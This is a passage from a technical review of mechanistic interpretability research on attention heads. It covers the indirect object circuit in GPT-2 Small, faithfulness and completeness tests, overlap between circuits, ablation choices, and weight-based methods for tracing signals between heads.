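Each measurement in the invented case is correct. The researcher could find the missing behaviour by adding up the small effects before discarding them, or by lowering the threshold to 0.4, which would leave more heads to explain. Neither remedy works for duplicate heads, which the researcher has to ablate together. GPT-2 Small has about 17 million possible groups of four heads, so the researcher needs other evidence to choose which group to ablate.

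Small effects from single heads are common enough to be a problem when a circuit is drawn head by head. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablates heads that help models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, and concludes that the functions of individual heads may overlap. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), flattening one head's attention at a time showed the same trends as flattening all attention, but more weakly. The difference was clearest in models with two or more heads of the kind under study. But flattening all attention also disables all the other heads, so a function shared between heads of that kind may not explain the whole difference.

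Wang and colleagues devised a stricter test called completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two scores. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the scores should stay close. The scores stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

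They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. The effects of leaving out heads that help and heads that hinder may have cancelled out. The simpler circuit did much worse on completeness when tested with random sets of heads and whole classes of heads, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the less complete explanation.

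### What does it mean for two circuits to share heads?

Two circuits can include the same head but use it for different computations. For example, a head that finds names in some texts and brackets in others could belong to one circuit for names and another for brackets. In principle, two circuits could consist of exactly the same heads, with every head playing a different role in each circuit.

Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task whose prompts list three objects with their colours and ask for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Four were only in the indirect object circuit and three only in the other. Two sets of these sizes drawn at random from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads, so chance can't explain the overlap.

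Unrelated tasks are a better comparison than chance, because some heads may help with almost every task. Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for predicting a later year and for naming a country's capital. Between 17% and 25% of the components in these circuits also appeared in the indirect object or Colored Objects circuits. The 78% overlap between the indirect object and Colored Objects circuits is a share of both circuits combined. Measured the same way, the overlaps with the unrelated tasks would be about 7 to 10%, so Colored Objects is unusually close to the indirect object task.

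Merullo and colleagues have more direct evidence of a shared computation. In both the indirect object task and Colored Objects, the mover heads attend to the possible answers and copy them. The three inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours and don't help. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

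This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition and mover heads works the same way on both tasks. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the connection in Colored Objects, because the researchers supplied the missing signal. The inhibition heads also show that a head can be active on a task without being part of its circuit.

Overlap can also understate how similar two circuits are. In GPT-2 XL, the two tasks shared none of their ten most important heads. But five of the ten heads for the indirect-object task, four movers and one negative mover, behaved the same way on both tasks. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same thing and rely on different ones for each task.

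Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, question whether shared components show a shared algorithm. They used EAP-IG, an automated method that estimates the effects of patching from gradients, to find circuits for six tasks in five models. Ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. A second method gave a difference of 5.4 points.

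However, these circuits include whole MLP blocks as well as heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks and only three of them heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. This result doesn't contradict the 78% figure, which counts only heads, but it shows why a claim about reuse needs unrelated tasks as a control.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

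The published 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues disabled the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Some of these tests gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, and others gave scores above 100%.

Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves in place some connections that aren't part of the circuit. Ablating individual connections gave higher scores. Scores were lower when activations were replaced with those from another prompt instead of an average, and when ablation was done at every token position instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out.

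No ablation is simply correct, as Miller and colleagues illustrated with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head needs each token's position, which it gets through a connection from the input. If we replace the signal on that connection with one from another text (patching), nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every text. If we replace it with zero, the model fails. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, all three automated methods they tried found that circuit perfectly.

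The choice of ablation also matters for identifying indirect objects. With zero ablation, the circuit includes the mechanism that decides a name should come next. Mean ablation leaves that decision in place, so the circuit covers only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task.

A circuit's score can even depend on whether you average over prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, and worried that the published circuit matches the model only on average.

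Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. In their experiments, the worst scores came from prompts on which the full model's preference was close to zero, so a small absolute error became a huge percentage. This convincingly explains the outliers, but it doesn't explain why the average changes with the type of ablation.

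### Does one task have one circuit?

Researchers usually average each component's effect over many prompts and report one circuit for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this can merge separate mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. Then they looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with these results:

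| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is faithful to both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. It shares 28% of its connections with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. A circuit can therefore score highly on a set of prompts even if it combines two mechanisms that each handle part of the set.

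Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences about two people and about three. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. For indirect objects, they transferred in both directions for three of 21 pairs. One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, so it is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in both directions.

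Wu and colleagues found similar differences between sentence templates in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. When GPT-2 Small had to choose a singular or plural verb, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also reports that circuits for indirect objects cluster by prompt format.

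Li and Subramani's results seem to conflict with this. They found that, on average, most of the components in one prompt's circuit recurred in at least half of the circuits for the same task (a median of 88.6% with EAP-IG). The conflict may be partly because they compared components, whereas Wu and colleagues compared connections. The same heads and MLP blocks can be important on two templates but pass information to one another along different routes in each.

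Some of the variation comes from the search method. ACDC, an automated method, tests connections one at a time and removes those that seem unnecessary. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer produces substantially different circuits. Duplicate heads could cause this, because once ACDC has removed one, the other becomes necessary. A list of heads from a single run could then be faithful and still omit heads that would have worked equally well.

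*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates variation due to the sample of prompts from variation due to the researcher's choice of intervention. Wu and colleagues reduced the variation between samples by estimating the importance of connections more carefully, but the differences between templates remained and may tell us something about the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines circuit stability as the consistency of a model's circuit across subtasks, and reports that it predicts how well the model generalises.

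### What a head-level circuit can still show

A circuit claim can be true of a particular distribution of prompts even if every head in the circuit has other roles elsewhere. Wang and colleagues described what certain heads do on 15 templates. That description isn't wrong just because one of the heads also suppresses repeated words in other texts. It becomes wrong only if someone applies it to everything the head does, or to every sentence with an indirect object.

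Researchers can find some shared behaviours while still using heads as the unit of analysis. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating a whole class of heads and then repeating the search. This works when researchers can guess which heads belong together, as they could with several heads that all copied names. It is less likely to reveal a behaviour made up of weak contributions from heads that seem unrelated.

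The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the indirect object by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

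Unlimited templates could still use a small number of circuits, as the two groups in the verb task illustrate. Wu and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they suggest that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. The more immediate problem is that researchers have no principled way to predict which circuit a new template will use.

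### Switching off a head to remove a behaviour

Switching off a head can fail to remove a behaviour because other heads also produce it. In GPT-2 Small, switching off the name movers, which have the clearest role in completing these sentences correctly, would reduce the logit difference by only 5%. An edit may also fail on new wording. When Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

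If the head has other roles, switching it off can have the intended effect and still cause damage elsewhere. Evidence on how much damage to expect is mixed. The broad damage that Li and Subramani measured came from circuits containing many MLP blocks, so it is weak evidence about the effect of removing one head.

Results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that switching off a few heads can impair one ability far more than most others. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off one selected head lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, from 78.5% to 50.4% and left a general score unchanged. Switching off five heads lowered accuracy to 30.1% and the general score by 1.1 points. The model still solved almost a third of the problems, so the ability didn't depend entirely on those five heads.

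A head can also lose a rare role without much effect on a general score. If switching off the line-width head made Claude Haiku 3.5 worse at handling years, most benchmark questions would be unaffected. Before relying on such an edit, researchers would need to examine what the head does on a broad sample of text and test those behaviours separately. They would also need to test the unwanted behaviour on templates they hadn't used to find the head, since a backup head or a second circuit might still produce it there.

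## How can a circuit claim be made below the level of the head?

Researchers can describe a circuit in finer detail than a list of heads while still studying the original model. They can use features of a layer's output as the nodes, or describe each connection by the direction along which one head's output affects another. Much of this work uses the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small because its heads are already familiar and researchers can compare the finer description with them.

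### Which side of "and"?

Wang and colleagues had found that induction and duplicate token heads supply later heads with the position of the first "John", but they couldn't say how the model represents that position. It might be a place in the sentence or a distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane and colleagues looked for the answer with the same kind of autoencoder that they used for their census of heads. For a given layer, they wrote the combined head outputs z as

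$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its direction, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of z that the autoencoder misses. Because they kept the error term, the sum equals the original output exactly, and the model's behaviour changes only when they remove a feature. They removed the features of layer 5 one at a time, and for three of them, removal clearly lowered the logit difference between the two names. All three features were active at repeated words and marked whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

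They then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They wrote prompts that changed the names, shifted their positions with an extra sentence at the start, and moved the two mentions of the repeated name further apart with extra text, but kept that name on the same side of "and". When they patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention from these prompts into the original run, 93% of the logit difference remained, on a scale where zero ablation of the same outputs counts as 0%. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

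The "alongside" result is strong evidence against a general signal such as "second name in the sentence", because "alongside" would leave that signal intact. But 43% is well above zero, so the layers may also send other information, or respond weakly to "alongside". Testing "or" and lists with commas would show whether the signal depends on the word "and" itself or on joined names more generally.

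The features describe what a layer writes, and researchers can compute how much each head contributes to a feature on a given text. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the features don't explain why the heads attended where they did. The method also requires an autoencoder for every layer. On ordinary text, the autoencoders for layers 5 and 6 recover 85% and 82% of the loss that zero ablation would cause. Kissane and colleagues checked separately that the reconstructions work on the indirect object sentences, but researchers can't find a mechanism that lies in the error term by removing features one by one.

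### A channel from one head to another

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the signals in the weights. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a head's OV matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=0}^{63} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Piece i reads the direction u_i, writes the direction v_i and has strength s_i. The read directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the write directions. The pieces depend only on W_OV, so changing the basis inside the head doesn't affect them.

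If piece i matters to the attention of a later head, that head's QK matrix should respond strongly to v_i. For a single piece, the measure that Merullo and colleagues used simplifies to

$$\frac{\lVert v_i^{\top} W_{QK} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A random direction would score about 0.04 in GPT-2 Small. When the researchers applied the measure to whole heads, pairs known to interact scored no more reliably than random pairs. Single pieces gave a much clearer result. Piece 2 of head 8.6, counting from zero, scored five standard deviations above the average piece of that head when paired with name mover head 9.9.

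In the prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", duplicate token head 3.0 writes at the second "John" along two directions that the S-inhibition heads read through their values. At "to", each S-inhibition head writes mainly along one direction that head 9.9 reads through its query. Head 9.9 then attends less to "John" and more to "Mary".

Merullo and colleagues edited this channel by setting the strength of one piece to zero. They then measured how much more head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring piece from one S-inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, though the edit had little effect in head 7.3. The reductions are modest, but each edit leaves the other S-inhibition heads working.

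In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with different multiples of the direction that its piece 1 writes. Multiples at one end of the range made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and multiples at the other end made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names in the sentence, so the signal concerns the names' order, not their identity. Random heads and other pieces didn't have this effect.

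In sentences of this form, the first name is also the one before "and", so this experiment can't separate a name's order from its position relative to "and". The test with "alongside" can separate them, but only for the information leaving layers 5 and 6.

The channel can also distinguish more than two items. In another task, the prompt listed several objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues could direct head 9.9 to different items by varying three pieces together, though the regions of settings for individual items began to break up at around nine or ten objects. With three objects, setting the pieces to the region for the right item raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. The researchers used the right answer to choose the region, so the result shows that head 9.9 can follow such a signal but doesn't show that the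 model normally produces a good one.

This analysis needs no extra training, but it requires a good idea of which heads interact, and that is easier to get for GPT-2 Small because the model is unusually well studied. The analysis also failed on one of the best-known connections between heads, in which the output of a previous-token head is read through an induction head's keys. The researchers couldn't compute the scores for queries and keys in models with rotary position encoding.

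### Choosing the directions from the input

A head may use different directions on different texts. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, therefore applied the decomposition to the QK matrix and chose the pieces separately for each pair of tokens. If p_k and r_k are the directions that piece k reads in the query and key positions, and σ_k is its strength, the score from position m to position n is

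$$s_{mn} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\,(x_m \cdot p_k)(x_n \cdot r_k)$$

They treated the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. If the terms are 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four add up to −0.5, so the signal is the 6 and the 4. In GPT-2 Small, the signal usually had at most 20 of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. The previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one term, while the duplicate token head 3.0 used many, as we would expect of a head that compares whole tokens.

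*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports that this reliance on a few pieces of the matrix emerges during training and disappears if the singular vectors are rotated at random. The largest contributions often came from some of the weakest pieces, so keeping only the strongest could discard the signal.

To trace a connection backwards, Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head wrote along the selected directions. For head 9.9 at the last token, using all 64 directions implicated many heads. With only the selected directions, head 8.6 stood out, followed by 7.3 and 7.9. All three are S-inhibition heads. Removing one of these signals usually lowered the logit difference, and doubling it raised the difference. When they edited a signal only where the later head reads it, the vectors before and after the edit usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

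A large score doesn't guarantee much attention, because tokens compete in the softmax. Franco and Crovella later looked for signals with a provable causal relation to attention in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). The poster for that work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replaces the softmax with "relative attention", which is a token's score minus the average score of the others. Any token with more than an equal share of the attention has positive relative attention, but a token with positive relative attention can have less than an equal share. Suppose that one of ten tokens scores 2, another scores 5 and the other eight score −1. The first token's relative attention is about 2.3, but it receives less than 5% of the attention.

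*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* improves on this by recomputing the softmax. The method removes contributions in order of their estimated importance until the actual attention weight falls below a threshold. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, this cut the average circuit from 639 connections to 154. The smaller circuit is easier to read, but it can leave out contributions that matter. For example, if three equal contributions support the attention and removing two takes the weight below the threshold, the circuit omits the third.

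The resulting circuits show that one head can do the same job using different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a signal at "Kelly" that was automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding, since "Kelly" comes after "and". When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 receives more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. A circuit made of whole heads would include 9.9 in both cases and would not show this difference.

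These descriptions should be treated with caution. A language model wrote them, and a second one judged whether each description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. By that test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The tracing takes only one run of the model on a single prompt. It can handle rotary encoding, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

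Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, choose directions for a whole task instead. They multiply every piece by a number between 0 and 1 and train these numbers to be as small as possible while preserving the model's predictions. Each task requires a separate optimisation and altered versions of its prompts. They conclude that name mover heads contain several overlapping subfunctions, but the single role of copying names could also use many directions.

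### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Singular directions come from one head's weights, so each head has its own set. QK attribution, the method of Kamath and colleagues, describes all the heads in a layer in terms of the same features, which makes it easier to compare what they respond to. The method needs an autoencoder for the residual stream, which splits the vector at each position into features, a constant c and an error e. The score becomes

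$$x_m W_{QK} x_n^{\top} = \Big(\sum_i a_i f_i + c + e_m\Big) W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j b_j g_j + c + e_n\Big)^{\top}$$

Multiplying out the query and key gives terms for pairs of features, as well as terms that involve the constant or the errors. Researchers can list the terms by size. A large term between the query's constant and a key feature means the head favours that feature whatever the current token is. For example, the heads that pick answers to multiple-choice questions have a general tendency to attend to correct answers.

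Researchers also need to know which heads used their attention to carry a given piece of information. Suppose feature s at position n affects feature t at position m in the next layer. The activations of the two features are a_s and a_t, and their directions are v_s and v_t. The credit for head h, which Kamath and colleagues call its head loading, is

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{mn}\, \big(v_s W_{OV}^h v_t^{\top}\big)$$

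If both activations are 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.8 and an OV term of 0.5 has a loading of 0.4. A second head with a weight of 0.9 and an OV term of 0.1 attends more but has a loading of only 0.09.

The formula covers one attention layer at a time. If the two features were many layers apart, the number of possible routes through the heads between them would be enormous. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream with features at every layer, which requires training an autoencoder for each layer. Replacing the attention layers with multi-token transcoders would also work in principle, but in practice the errors built up too much from layer to layer.

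They applied the method to a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sally". Working backwards from the prediction, they found that a small set of heads carried "Sally" features from the earlier mention to the final "Aunt". Two tendencies determined where these heads attended, one towards names in general and the other towards names of aunts and uncles.

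The next step was to explain how "Sally" came to be marked as an aunt's name. Previous-token heads carried the "Aunt" information forward to "Sally". They attended to "Aunt" mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matched a "title preceding a name" feature in the key, so even this familiar part of induction depended on what the words meant.

To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", without changing what the heads could copy from there. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to edit 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

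This explains one completion in detail, but not induction in general. For instance, the analysis ignores position, which would matter if the text mentioned several people with titles. Kamath and colleagues say their names for heads describe what the heads do on that prompt only. Lee and colleagues' covariance method can identify a rule over many prompts, but only for a property the researchers choose in advance.

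QK attribution explains attention scores more directly than attention weights do. It lists the terms for every token, including those that lower a score, but researchers have to search by hand for the competing tokens that mattered. Error terms can also hide part of a circuit. In a question about when World War II ended, they obscured the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model recognised the right answer. Their treatment of MLP layers is approximate, so it may not carry over to a slightly different text.

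### What should a claim about a head report?

A circuit claim needs to describe its inputs in more detail than the name of a task. In GPT-2 Small, circuits for identifying indirect objects fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". Researchers should therefore report results for each name order and template as well as the average, and test some templates they didn't use to find the circuit.

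A claim about what a head does in general also needs evidence from ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small are mainly active in lists and other places where the text should avoid repetition, which suggests that their role is broader than choosing between two names. Franco and Crovella ran a more limited check on 256 passages from The Pile, a large collection of text. Attention scores on these passages also depended on few directions, but this doesn't show that the directions mean the same thing as in the indirect object sentences. Researchers could sample places where a signal is strong and report how many fit its description, as Luger and colleagues did with whole heads.

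Readers of a claim about a subspace need to know how the researchers chose it, how many dimensions it has and whether random directions have the same effect. They also need to know whether the edited activations resemble any that the model produces itself. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first depends on the name but has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but would change the prediction if it weren't. If two prompts differ by (2, 0), patching along the diagonal adds (1, 1). This changes the prediction by making the second coordinate nonzero, which never happens in the unedited model.

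Merullo and colleagues checked for this illusion by patching their subspaces between nearly identical sentences. The patch removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average but changed which name the model preferred in only 35% of cases. On the same two measures, an earlier baseline scored −8% and 0%, and a direction optimised for the purpose scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The subspaces therefore matter a great deal, but the average alone overstates how fully they control the answer.

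Single ablations need joint ablations beside them. Nam et al. (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, find that a head's role depends on other heads and that a model can contain several small groups of heads, each sufficient for a task. An informal post, *attributing to interactions with gcpd and gwpd*, suggests comparing the effect of ablating a set of heads together with the sum of their separate effects:

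$$I(S) = E(S) - \sum_{h \in S} E(h)$$

E(S) is the damage from ablating the whole set S, and E(h) is the damage from ablating head h alone. If ablating either of two heads causes damage of 0.1 but ablating both causes damage of 2, I is 1.8, and each head can probably replace the other. If one head works only by supplying input to the other, ablating either or both might cause damage of 1, which would make I −1. A value near zero may mean that the heads act independently, or that effects of both kinds cancel out.

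The same comparison works for signals within heads. Franco and Crovella removed signals that two first-layer heads, 0.9 and 0.11, send to later heads. Removing both heads' signals did more damage than removing either's alone. The damage was smaller when they removed the signals only at the inputs of the later heads they had traced, which suggests that the same information also reaches the prediction by other routes. Reporting only one of these edits would make the traced connections look either more or less necessary than they are.
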